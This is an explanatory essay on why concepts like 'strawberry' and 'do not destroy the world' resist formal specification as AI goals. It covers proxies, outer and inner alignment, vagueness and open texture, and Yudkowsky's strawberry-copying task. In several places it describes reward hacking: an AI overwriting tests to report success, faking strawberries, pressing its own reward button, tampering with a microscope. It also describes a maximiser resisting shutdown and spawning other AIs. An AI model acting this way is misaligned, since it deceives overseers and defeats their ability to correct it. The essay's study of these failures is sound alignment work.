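# Specifying fuzzy human concepts as formal goals for AI: "strawberry", "do not destroy the world", and what language models change

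## What it means to specify a goal for an AI

Specifying a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means defining what the system should achieve in a form it can act on. This is easy for chess, because the rules determine which positions count as a win, but nobody knows how to do it for most everyday things. A small child can fetch a strawberry, and any adult can tell whether the child got it right, but nobody can write a program that correctly decides whether any given object is a strawberry. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that an AI should not destroy the world, but no one has expressed that requirement as a formula.

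When one person asks another for something, the gap between what the request says and what the speaker wants does little harm, because the listener fills in what was left out. A powerful machine that takes its goal literally may not fill in those missing details. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave researchers the strawberry as a stock example. In his most famous version, an AI must put two strawberries that are identical cell for cell on a plate and do nothing else.

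### Specifications, rewards and proxies

A *specification* defines what an AI should achieve. It can be code, a formula, a learned scoring model or a written instruction such as "put a strawberry on this plate". Developers of language models often write specifications in ordinary prose. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes such documents as turning abstract human values into explicit rules, such as a ban on content that enables harm.

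A *formal specification* is a set of explicit rules that settles every case without human judgement. A program that returns "strawberry" for every object between 5 and 50 grams with a mostly red surface is a formal specification, but a bad one, because cherry tomatoes pass. A *goal concept* sorts states of the world into those the AI should bring about and those it should not. If the goal is to put a strawberry on a plate, the AI should bring about a state with a real strawberry on the plate. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, which designers build or train the AI to make large. For example, it might give 1 for a ripe strawberry on the plate, 0.3 for an unripe one and 0 for an empty plate.

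The *true objective* is what the designers want, and the *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that the AI gets. Someone who wants a strawberry to eat might reward the AI whenever an image classifier labels a photograph of the plate "strawberry"; the meal is the true objective and the label is the proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two and gives examples from ordinary machine learning. A cow detector trained only on cows on grass may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. A driving system trained to imitate human drivers learns to roll through stop signs. It can also raise its average score by improving on wide, empty roads while getting worse at rare hazards, because rare cases hardly affect the average. Better systems also find subtler gaps, such as code that passes every supplied test but still contains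 a bug. The paper treats mathematics as an exception, because when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the proxy matches the true objective. The strawberry task has no equivalent checker.

Their remedy is to replace the single proxy with many modest ones. Each requirement $i$ consists of a loss function that measures failure, a distribution of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold $\tau_i$ up to which failure is acceptable. Write $L_i(h)$ for the average loss of a system $h$ over the situations of requirement $i$. The designer looks for the $h$ that minimises

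$$\Pr_{i\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[L_i(h) > \tau_i\right],$$

the chance that $h$ violates a requirement drawn at random from the whole population $\mathcal{T}$ of requirements. For a strawberry fetcher, one requirement might concern plastic fruit and another mouldy fruit, and a superb record on mouldy fruit would not make up for failure on plastic. Designers can then measure how far success on the training requirements overstates success on the population. From the formula that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove, 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 fresh examples suffice to estimate that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But somebody has to supply a population of requirements that together amount to "strawberry", and they leave this part of the problem open.

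### Three ways to give an AI a goal

Designers can write the goal in code, let the AI learn it from examples or ratings, or point to something the AI already represents.

Writing a goal in code gives the most control to anyone able to do it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build a research programme on this approach with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification, relative to the model. One of their examples is the rule that an AI should never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. Formalising this rule requires formal definitions of "harm" and "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical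 proposals for both and acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general. They also expect a substantial gap between what designers specify and what they intend, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

People can recognise strawberries without being able to define them, so a teacher can try to convey the concept by showing an AI some objects and marking which are strawberries. But the AI receives a pattern of pixels from a camera, as Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. The teacher means that a strawberry caused the image. A system that instead learned "this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry" could meet its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its own webcam.

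*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his alignment work, describes a training setup with two people. One places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and the other presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Later the AI chooses or makes the objects itself. It can get the button pressed by making a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, or by making a small robot that runs across the room and pushes the button. Each label is the last step in a chain of causes that runs from a strawberry farm through the fruit, the woman's eyes and her judgement to her finger. The designers want the AI to learn the link called "strawberry", but the links nearer the button fit the labels better. If she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry by accident, only a theory of button presses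 explains the label. So a system that understands its teachers well will find that the wrong concept fits best, which is why the trouble might show up only after the system has become very capable.

One remedy is a conservative system that would stay close to the examples, down to the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. A system might also ask its teachers which concept they meant, but it would have to use words or detailed descriptions. If it tested a convincing fake instead, the woman would always press the button, which would confirm the wrong theory. Designers could also try to prevent the learned concept from depending on the AI's model of the woman. Arbital warns that the AI may still learn the barred concept as some very complicated property of the fruit that amounts to "would fool her".

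Pointing relies on the AI's own model of the world. A system that accurately predicts what happens in kitchens and on farms presumably represents strawberries somewhere, and the designers could tie the goal to that representation without describing the fruit themselves. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, studies a small version of the problem. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern that travels across the grid. ARC tries to locate the glider inside a model by searching for the reason behind particular correlations in the model's output, and expects the same approach to apply to "strawberry" inside a model of quantum physics. A plain request to a language model is a loose version of pointing, since the word "strawberry" works only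 through what the model already associates with it.

### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment is a relation, so anyone making a claim about it has to state what should agree with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three uses of the term in the research literature: that a system reliably does the tasks people set it, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable system does not pursue goals that would lead it to take over. The strawberry example comes from writers who use the term in the third sense, and who commonly divide the relation into two parts.

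*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Training searches through the possible settings of a neural network for one that scores well on a chosen criterion, the base objective. The resulting network may itself search for plans that score well on a criterion of its own. It acquires this inner criterion because the criterion happened to produce good scores in training, not because a programmer wrote it. *Outer alignment* means that the base objective matches what the programmers intend, and *inner alignment* means that the network's own criterion matches the base objective.

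Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner kind of failure with an agent that learns to run mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an agent with the goal "reach something red" scores as well as one with the goal "reach a door", but it does worse in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Training doesn't distinguish the two goals because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the learned objective and the training cost have to agree only on the training data.

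The strawberry question is mainly one of outer alignment. Even if inner alignment were completely solved, so that a network always took on exactly the objective it was trained on, the designers would still have to supply that objective. For "put a strawberry on the plate" they have only proxies, such as the pressed button, so the AI would pursue button presses. Inner alignment can also fail, since a system trained on flawless labels might still learn "small red thing", as the maze runner did.

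Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, gives outer and inner misalignment more practical meanings. Outer misalignment means that the reward function encourages behaviour the programmer did not want, as when it rewards code for passing tests and the AI replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. Inner misalignment arises because an agent judges new plans by a learned estimate of reward, which can be wrong about plans unlike any it has met. Byrnes adds that almost all reward functions in the literature depend only on outward behaviour, so a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. The button in the webcam example has the same defect, because it also rewards anything mistaken for a strawberry.

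### Does the AI need an objective to score well on?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the division of alignment into inner and outer problems. The division suits one strategy, in which designers capture what they want in a scoring procedure so well that even a very smart optimiser cannot game it, and then get the AI to care only about the score. Turner thinks this strategy is unnecessary and harder than the alignment problem itself. An AI that pursues high evaluations of its diamond-making plans is not pursuing diamonds, so it has every reason to look for mistakes in the evaluation. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluation will contain mistakes the AI can exploit.

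Turner compares the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, to a chisel. It changes the network a little at each step and need not resemble the desired result, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Turner argues that people came by their values in a similar way, and that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is plainly not maximising the reward signals of his own brain. Researchers have failed to write a safe objective for making diamonds, for protecting humans and for moving strawberries onto plates. Because these tasks differ hugely in complexity, he suspects that the obstacle is the demand for an ungameable score, which all of them share. Turner accepts that designers would still have to predict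 which goals a given course of training produces. He calls this the real bottleneck and offers no method for it.

davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, agrees with a good part of this. The name is the online handle of David Dalrymple, whose programme of mathematical guarantees came later. He holds that inner alignment is neither necessary for safety nor sufficient. A faithful computer copy of a very ethical person would contain all sorts of goals besides the official one and still be safe, while an AI with the right goal could kill everyone through incompetence. But he keeps the demand for an explicit objective, and his reason is proof. Let $J$ be a function that gives a number to every policy $\pi$, where a policy is a complete rule for how the AI behaves. If every policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score is safe, and if a training process yields such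 a policy with probability above $p$, then the trained AI is safe with probability above $p$. Nobody can prove either premise unless $J$ is well defined, and $J$ has to cover what the AI would do in situations that never arose in training. For that it needs a formal model of the world.

Turner replied in the comments that policies that exploit errors in $J$ very probably exist. Davidad conceded this for most choices of $J$ and counted it as an outer alignment failure. He thought people would have to find formal concepts that reliably identify at least the worst outcomes. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, thought it was hopeless to define the AI's environment that precisely and was more hopeful about methods that fall short of proof.

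The answer depends on how much assurance one wants. If Turner's argument is right, developers do not need a strawberry score that can withstand a superhuman search for loopholes. They would still have to check, after training, whether the AI's goal concerns strawberries or things that look like strawberries, and that check also requires a criterion, though a much less demanding one.

### How small the strawberry problem is

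Yudkowsky deliberately kept the example small. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* limits it to conveying a local concept of "strawberry" that distinguishes edible strawberries from plastic or poisonous ones well enough for the task "just give Sally a strawberry". It sets aside whether the AI mugs somebody to get the fruit, what side effects its plan has, the rest of human values, and philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. On this view, people understand the word well enough as long as nobody deliberately tries to fool them. Because these questions are excluded, moral disagreement cannot explain a failure to convey the concept.

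In the comments on the article, Christiano objected that it would be hard to separate such problems, or to tell which were real, before somebody had explained what a goal is, what a concept is and roughly what the whole system looks like. Yudkowsky replied that these questions have obvious formulations for an idealised AI with unlimited computing power. A concept, he wrote, is something that "discretely or fuzzily classifies states of the world" into positive and negative instances. For an agent that settles for a good enough result, a goal concept describes the set of worlds it tries to reach. The general version is a utility function, which ranks all outcomes by number. He granted that in a neural network trained by reinforcement the notion of a separable goal is "more ephemeral". That concession matters more now, because today's leading systems are neural networks trained partly by reinforcement.

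Christiano then asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. Yudkowsky answered that communicating a goal means communicating a goal concept to an agent that will then optimise for it. Christiano also asked whether the problem was just value learning (teaching an AI what people value) for values that are simple, local and free of philosophical difficulties. Yudkowsky largely agreed, but he wanted one term for learning any goal concept and another for learning the whole of human morality.

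## Why ordinary concepts such as "strawberry" resist exact definition

To turn "strawberry" into a formal specification, a designer has to choose the features that make something a strawberry and write them down as a rule. The obvious candidates are appearance, botanical structure, DNA and taste.

A rule about colour and shape might accept any cone-shaped object between two and six centimetres long with a mostly red surface dotted with small seeds. A botanical rule would require the swollen base of a *Fragaria* flower with achenes (the dry specks that most people take for seeds) on the outside. A genetic rule might require cells whose DNA is at least 99% identical to a reference sequence from a cultivated strawberry. Taste is harder to formalise because a panel of tasters would bring human judgement back in. A chemical rule might instead require the aroma compounds of ripe strawberries in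 their usual proportions and no poison above the legal limit. The table applies these rules to five awkward objects.

| Object | Colour and shape | Botanical structure | Genome | Taste and edibility | What most people would call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax model | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | not a strawberry |
| Ripe fruit of a white variety | rejects | accepts | accepts | depends on its aroma | a strawberry |
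| Unripe green fruit | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects | a strawberry, but not one to serve |
| Leaf of a strawberry plant | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | not a strawberry |
| Strawberry-flavoured boiled sweet | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | not a strawberry |

The botanical rule works best, failing only on the unripe fruit, and only for somebody who wants to eat it. Requiring the right aroma would fix this, but the combined rule would exclude some white varieties and many bland supermarket strawberries. It would also depend on decisions by botanists, who once placed the mock strawberry, a creeping plant with red and almost tasteless fruit, in *Fragaria* and later moved it to another genus, so the same fruit would have passed the botanical part of the rule at one time and failed it later.

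Designers can keep patching a definition, but every patch uses words that need rules of their own, such as how swollen the flower base must be or how red "mostly red" is. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that even simple words like "red" and "sweet" raise such questions. This did not trouble him, because he thought an explanation needs to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding somebody could imagine.

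### Borderline cases and unforeseen cases

A strawberry forms as the base of its flower swells a little every day, and no particular hour marks the beginning of the fruit. Philosophers call a word *vague* when it has borderline cases like this. The classic puzzle about vagueness is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, it began as a series of questions attributed to Eubulides of Miletus. Is one grain of wheat a heap? Are two? The person answering eventually has to say yes, and then has to say which grain made the difference.

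Suppose that a camera photographs a green strawberry once a second for a week while it ripens, and let $R(n)$ mean that the fruit is ripe in photograph $n$. The two premises

$$\neg R(0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg R(n) \rightarrow \neg R(n+1)\ \text{ for every } n$$

together imply that the fruit is still not ripe in photograph 604,800, where it is plainly red. Nobody can see a difference between neighbouring photographs, so the second premise is hard to deny, but denying it means that one particular second made the fruit ripe. Most theorists think that the argument contains a mistake which they can find, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, though they have proposed several different ones.

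A formal rule can set an arbitrary cutoff for ripeness, such as requiring that 80% of the surface be red. This does little harm for strawberries, because plenty of fruit falls well above or below the cutoff. The cutoff is also a property of the rule rather than the fruit. Russell (1923) complained in *Vagueness* that philosophers attribute the properties of language to the world. Ripening illustrates his point, since the fruit has a definite colour at every moment and only the word "ripe" lacks an exact boundary.

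Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, described a different kind of gap in 1945 and called it *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate $P$ as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the established use of $P$ nor the facts about the world determine whether $P$ applies. Waismann imagines a man who checks that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The established use of "cat" does not determine whether this is a strange cat or a new species, because nobody has ever had to decide such a case. Waismann also imagines a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits an unknown kind of radiation. He thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because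 nobody can write rules for possibilities that have not occurred to anyone.

For strawberries, such a case would be red, fragrant, seed-dotted flesh grown from cultured cells, without a plant or a flower. It fails the botanical rule but meets the rules about appearance, DNA and taste. Speakers have always been able to assume that these features come together. Shapiro and Roberts point out that open texture can appear when such an assumption fails. They borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn: technology now allows one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up, and "mother" was never adapted to choosing between them. Speakers can then make a new decision to settle the case one way or the other, let the word take on two meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A formal specification written beforehand also classifies the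 lab-grown flesh, but its classification does not reflect a decision that anybody made.

Philosophers who follow Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke would object that words like "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar samples, which science can discover. On their view, chemists who switched from defining gold by its spectrum to defining it by its atomic number were describing the same thing more accurately. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they note that this method works only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and that somebody must first determine which words name natural kinds. "Strawberry" is an awkward candidate for a natural kind because the leaf has the same DNA as the fruit.

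### Family resemblance and typical examples

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* documents the roots of Waismann's idea in Wittgenstein's work, but Wittgenstein's best-known example, games, concerns ordinary cases. Board games, card games and ball games share many features, but no single feature is common to all of them. Patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein compares these overlapping similarities to family resemblances, and the concept to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres. He dismisses as a play on words the reply that all games share the feature of having at least one property on a long list. A programmer could use that list as a rule if somebody could complete it, but Wittgenstein holds that speakers use "game" without setting a fixed boundary. "Harm" and "help" are much more like "game"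 than "strawberry" is, since strawberries have a common ancestry and structure.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category various things were. Their ratings largely agreed, with oranges and apples rated as excellent examples of fruit and olives as poor ones. If membership itself comes in degrees, a yes-or-no rule leaves out something that people know. But these ratings alone do not show that a concept lacks an exact definition. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman later found that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, although "odd number" has an exact definition. Similarly, a misshapen strawberry can be a poor example and still be a strawberry.

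### Purposes and values

How we group things also depends on why we are grouping them. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, as Shapiro and Roberts observe, while biologists have reason to group them with oranges. A botanist collecting samples may want the green strawberry, a hungry person does not, and someone decorating a shop window may prefer the wax one.

People often leave the purpose of a request unstated. Wittgenstein imagines someone who asks another person to show the children a game, then objects when the children learn to gamble with dice. The speaker did not mean that sort of game, even though gambling need not have crossed his mind when he asked. So designers cannot find out everything an instruction excludes by asking what the speaker was thinking at the time.

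People disagree about the boundaries of words like "harm" and "person" because of what follows from where they are drawn. Hardly anyone would mind if a coin toss decided whether the white variety is a strawberry. But whether a human embryo is a person affects what others may do to it, so anyone who defines "person" sharply takes a side in a moral dispute. Wittgenstein illustrated a similar difference by comparing definition to drawing a sharp copy of a blurred picture. If the picture shows a blurred red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would be reasonable copies. If the colours merge without any hint of an outline, a circle or a heart would be as good a copy as a rectangle. He thought that anyone looking for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this second position.

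### Whether a usable specification needs an exact definition

The lack of an exact definition of "strawberry" rules out a usable specification for an AI only if a usable specification must agree with people in every possible case. Human instructions do not meet that standard. "Stand roughly there", said with a wave of the hand, usually works, and in *Philosophical Investigations* Wittgenstein denies that "inexact" means "unusable". He also makes exactness depend on the goal, suggesting that nobody is inexact for failing to tell a joiner the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch.

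An AI with a task does not have to classify everything, either. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that people would accept as success, and $D$ the set that the specification accepts. An exact definition requires $D = S$. To be usable, a specification needs only

$$D \subseteq S,$$

with at least one outcome in $D$ that the AI can bring about. "A whole red fruit from the punnet that Sally bought this morning" excludes nearly every strawberry on Earth, including the borderline ones, and the task does not suffer for it.

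Russell denied that definitions could solve the problems of vague words, partly because he thought nobody could define a precise predicate in vague terms. Sorensen (1988) argues in *Precisification by Means of Vague Predicates* that this is sometimes possible. For instance, "a small whole number below one" contains the vague word "small" but fits only zero. Similarly, "the ripe one" picks out exactly one strawberry when a plate holds one red strawberry and five green ones.

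This approach depends on having plenty of clear cases and being free to choose among them. An AI told not to harm anyone has much less freedom, because almost every plan affects somebody. If it accepted only plans that are clearly harmless on every view of harm, it might find none.

Open texture is a problem even for the punnet rule, which is strict about colour and origin but does not mention sedatives injected into the fruit. The condition $D \subseteq S$ has to hold for every outcome the AI could bring about, including outcomes nobody thought to list, and a strong optimiser is likely to find some of the unlisted ones. Wittgenstein wrote that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose under normal circumstances. The same is true of a specification of "strawberry", so its designers need to know which circumstances count as normal.

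### Replacing the concept with a precise one

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap proposed that people should replace an everyday concept with a more exact one when they need to, a procedure he called *explication*. The replacement should be similar to the old concept, have exact rules, help in stating general laws and be as simple as those aims allow. One of his examples is temperature, which replaces the everyday concept "warm". Shapiro and Roberts give more ordinary examples. People could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall, and lawyers replace "home" with "domicile", which statutes define.

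Explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one, which deals with borderline cases and ends the search for a hidden true definition. Wittgenstein would agree that anyone may draw a boundary for a special purpose, but he could not recognise it as the one he had always had in mind, because he had not wanted to draw one at all. The new concept is only akin to the old one, and somebody has to judge whether it is close enough. Explication also does not remove open texture, since lawyers and scientists can make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand without being certain that they have excluded every doubt. If the term is "harm", whoever chooses the replacement also chooses whose view of harm to adopt.

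Science has made some concepts exact. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, and because atoms have whole numbers of protons, nothing lies between gold and platinum, at 78. "Diamond", a regular arrangement of carbon atoms, is similarly exact. No similar rule separates strawberries from other plants. Botanists can usually distinguish *Fragaria* from its relatives because the plants in between died out or never existed. Shapiro and Roberts note that biology concerns only creatures on this planet, or at least ones with a similar evolutionary history, and anyone who could make DNA with any sequence they chose could produce the missing plants.

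Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work in the 1960s, replaces yes and no with degrees of membership between 0 and 1. If a strawberry is ripe to degree $r$, it is "not ripe" to degree $1-r$, and two statements joined by "and" are together true to the lower of their two degrees. Suppose ripeness rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the $N = 604{,}800$ steps of the ripening film. Under the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule for conditionals, "if the fruit is not ripe in this photograph, it is not ripe in the next" is true to degree $1 - 1/N$. Each step of the paradox is almost completely true, but the shortfalls of $1/N$ add up to 1 over the $N$ steps, which makes the conclusion false.

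Graded scores also suit a reward function, which needs numbers. But somebody has to choose the degrees, and deciding whether a fruit is ripe to degree 0.50 or 0.51 is no easier than deciding when ripeness begins. Under the rule for "and", a fruit that is ripe to degree 0.5 is also, oddly, "ripe and not ripe" to degree 0.5. Degrees also do not help with the vat-grown strawberry, because people have not decided which features to measure.

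Sorensen takes his result to count against many-valued theories of vagueness, including fuzzy logic, and to support supervaluationism, which holds that a sentence is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. Designers could use the same test and let the AI treat an object as a strawberry only if it meets every reasonable definition. The fruit from Sally's punnet would pass, but the wax model and the vat-grown specimen would not. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest using several specifications at once. The test protects against any error that at least one of the definitions avoids, but not against an error that they all share.

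### The specification trap

A stronger claim is that no fixed specification can capture human values, however carefully it is written. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases a version of this claim on three premises. One is David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what ought to happen. Training data consist of facts, and a record that somebody preferred one answer to another looks the same whether that person acted from deep conviction, acted on a whim or misunderstood the options.

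Another premise comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it misrepresents values if some pairs have no ranking. Spizzirri argues that even if designers leave such pairs unranked, the system must still pick one option when it acts.

The remaining premise, the "extended frame problem", is that a fixed encoding of values will not fit situations that the AI itself creates. Suppose designers encode consent as explicit approval, and users then come to trust an AI assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval no longer reflects free choice, but it still counts as consent under the encoding.

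Researchers have partial remedies for each difficulty, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, and conflicting values prevent that. Facts alone cannot determine how to weigh conflicting values. Any solution fixed in advance also assumes that the concepts will keep their meanings.

In the February 2026 version of the argument, Spizzirri rejected the idea that a formal object can capture human values. In a later version, Spizzirri disclaims that conclusion and objects instead to *closure*, meaning that the system's objective and concepts stay fixed while it operates. Spizzirri accepts closed specifications for tools, provided that people also monitor and contain them, and directs the argument at autonomous systems.

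Little of this applies to "strawberry". Hume's gap does not arise, because what people call a strawberry is a fact about how they use a word. The labels in the webcam example were ambiguous, but only between two facts about the world. Handing Sally a strawberry also does not require sacrificing one basic value to another. The extended frame problem does apply, because it is open texture with the AI as the source of the new cases. The meaning of "consent" splits in Spizzirri's example much as that of "mother" does in Blackburn's. But the trap requires all three difficulties together, so people's failure to write a rule for "strawberry" is not evidence for it.

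The premises are more persuasive for human values, though there are answers to them. Because of Hume's gap between facts and norms, designers cannot derive a norm from data, but they can adopt one and defend it openly, as legislators do. Anyone who has to act faces conflicts between values, with or without a formula. Spizzirri acknowledges that the proposed alternative, an "open specification" that stays in continuous contact with human moral debate, would also require choosing between conflicting values. The supposed circularity is not conclusive either, since problems that depend on one another can be solved together, as simultaneous equations are.

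A fixed text can also provide for its own revision. Constitutions contain amendment procedures, and a specification could instruct an AI to stop and consult people when it meets a new kind of case. Spizzirri replies to similar proposals that the system would still interpret people's answers within a framework that never changes. But any program that revises its concepts does so according to some code. If a fixed procedure for revision is enough to make a specification closed, it is hard to see what an open one would be. Spizzirri says the strongest objection to the paper is a related one, that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution, and leaves the answer to later work.

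Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also argues that human values do not define a single, fixed target. People disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and AI systems may change what they want. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. One proposal for the wider problem is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann replies that this only moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. However, people who disagree about values sometimes agree on a procedure, as when they accept the result of an election they lost.

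Researchers have done little to test how far values can be explicitly defined. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Preferences between two answers are easy to record, but their shortcomings do not show that a more careful definition of a particular value would fail.

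## The strawberry-copying task, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's strawberry example originally concerned how to ask an AI for a strawberry without getting a plastic one. This 2016 version, on Arbital, did not involve copying and left out side effects.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates side effects with a different example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn any field as people can, and a task-based AGI would do limited jobs for its users instead of pursuing its own long-term plans. The job here is to *just* paint all the cars on Earth pink. An AI that ignores the word "just" might paint everything pink, to be sure of covering whatever could count as a car. It might finish the cars and then fill the universe with tiny pink ones, or build another AI that does so. If its users tell it to change as little as possible, it might alter people's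 brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

The copying task combines the two concerns. Its best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Harris asked whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could help. Yudkowsky answered that people searching for the right English sentence are looking for the difficulty in the wrong place. He said that one task contains almost all of the difficulty of alignment: "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He introduced it as "the way I sometimes put it", so he had probably used it before.

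Moments later he added the plate and the restraint, restating the task as "Put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the whole damned universe." He thought this was already 90% of the work, if not 99%. Another version specifies "this particular plate here". His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), ended the task with "and then do nothing else". On the Bankless podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky asked for a copy of a given strawberry, identical "down to the cellular level, but not necessarily the atomic level", and for the world to survive.

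These versions differ. An AI that built a fortress around its strawberries and left everyone else alone would satisfy a requirement not to destroy the universe, but would violate a requirement to do nothing else.

### "Two strawberries"

Designers could avoid most borderline cases by naming a variety. But the strawberries only have to match each other, which gives the AI a reason to choose fruit that is easy to duplicate. One suggested method is to cut the genome down to the minimum that still counts as a strawberry, then grow the fruit in darkness and weightlessness to minimize variation. The easiest fruit to duplicate may therefore be the fruit that people are least sure counts as a strawberry. The Bankless version avoids most of this problem, because the original is plainly a strawberry and the copy has to match it.

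### "Identical at the level of cells but not molecules"

Two strawberries match at the level of cells if each cell in one has a counterpart in the other. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of cells in the two fruits, let $t(a)$ be the type of cell $a$, and let $x(a)$ be its position measured from the stalk. The fruits match if there is a one-to-one pairing $f$ of all the cells in $A$ with all the cells in $B$ such that

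$$t(f(a)) = t(a) \quad\text{and}\quad |x(f(a)) - x(a)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } a \in A.$$

To formalise "identical on the cellular level", someone has to choose the tolerance $\delta$ and the list of cell types, and decide whether a cell's shape, water content or stage of division must also match. One critic doubts that the phrase is scientifically meaningful. But almost any reasonable choices would serve the purpose, and a program could then check the result from a complete scan. This clause is therefore easier to formalise than the word "strawberry", although it is the most technical in the task.

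The phrase "but not molecular" could mean that the molecules need not match or that they must not match. The words "not necessarily" in the Bankless version show that the first reading is correct. Yudkowsky explained there that the two fruits should look the same under an ordinary optical microscope, though perhaps not under a scanning electron microscope. Used as a reward, this test would be another proxy, because an AI could also earn the reward by tampering with the microscope.

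Yudkowsky told Harris that he chose this task because the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology. Growers already propagate strawberries as clones, but genetically identical plants do not bear fruit with identical arrangements of cells. Small differences in the growth of one cell affect its neighbours and increase with each division. If a cell is about a tenth of a millimetre across, a cubic centimetre of flesh contains about a million cells, and they all have to match. Yudkowsky also wanted the task to be clearly possible, and a molecular match would not last because molecules in living tissue move constantly.

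The need for invention matters because people cannot easily check a plan they do not understand. Earlier in the same conversation, Yudkowsky imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the Middle Ages, who would not know that it cools a room because it depends on physical laws they had not discovered. An AI's overseers might understand its new biotechnology just as poorly.

### "On this plate"

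As with the strawberry in the webcam example, designers have to tie the goal to the plate itself, not to a camera's image of it. They also have to decide whether a replacement would be acceptable if somebody breaks the plate. A half-joking research plan for the task begins with preserving the plate for decades or possibly centuries.

None of the versions specifies how long the strawberries have to stay on the plate. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 if they end up there and 0 otherwise, and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. A plan's expected reward equals its probability of success, so a plan that succeeds with probability 0.999 beats one that succeeds with probability 0.99, however much disruption it causes. This is why Yudkowsky expects such an AI to build giant fortresses around the strawberries, prevent people from shutting it down and create other superintelligences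 to help. A deadline would not remove the incentive, because the AI could still raise its chances of success before the deadline.

Hardly anyone tries to push the probability of a single outcome as close to 1 as possible, perhaps because people want many things at once and each want limits the others. So intelligence does not require this behavior, but nobody has written down the balance of wants that prevents it.

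### "And nothing else"

Nobody can obey the "nothing else" clause literally. The atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and even an AI that did all its research in simulation would use electricity and eventually have to make something real. Critics therefore complain that the clause's limits are undefined.

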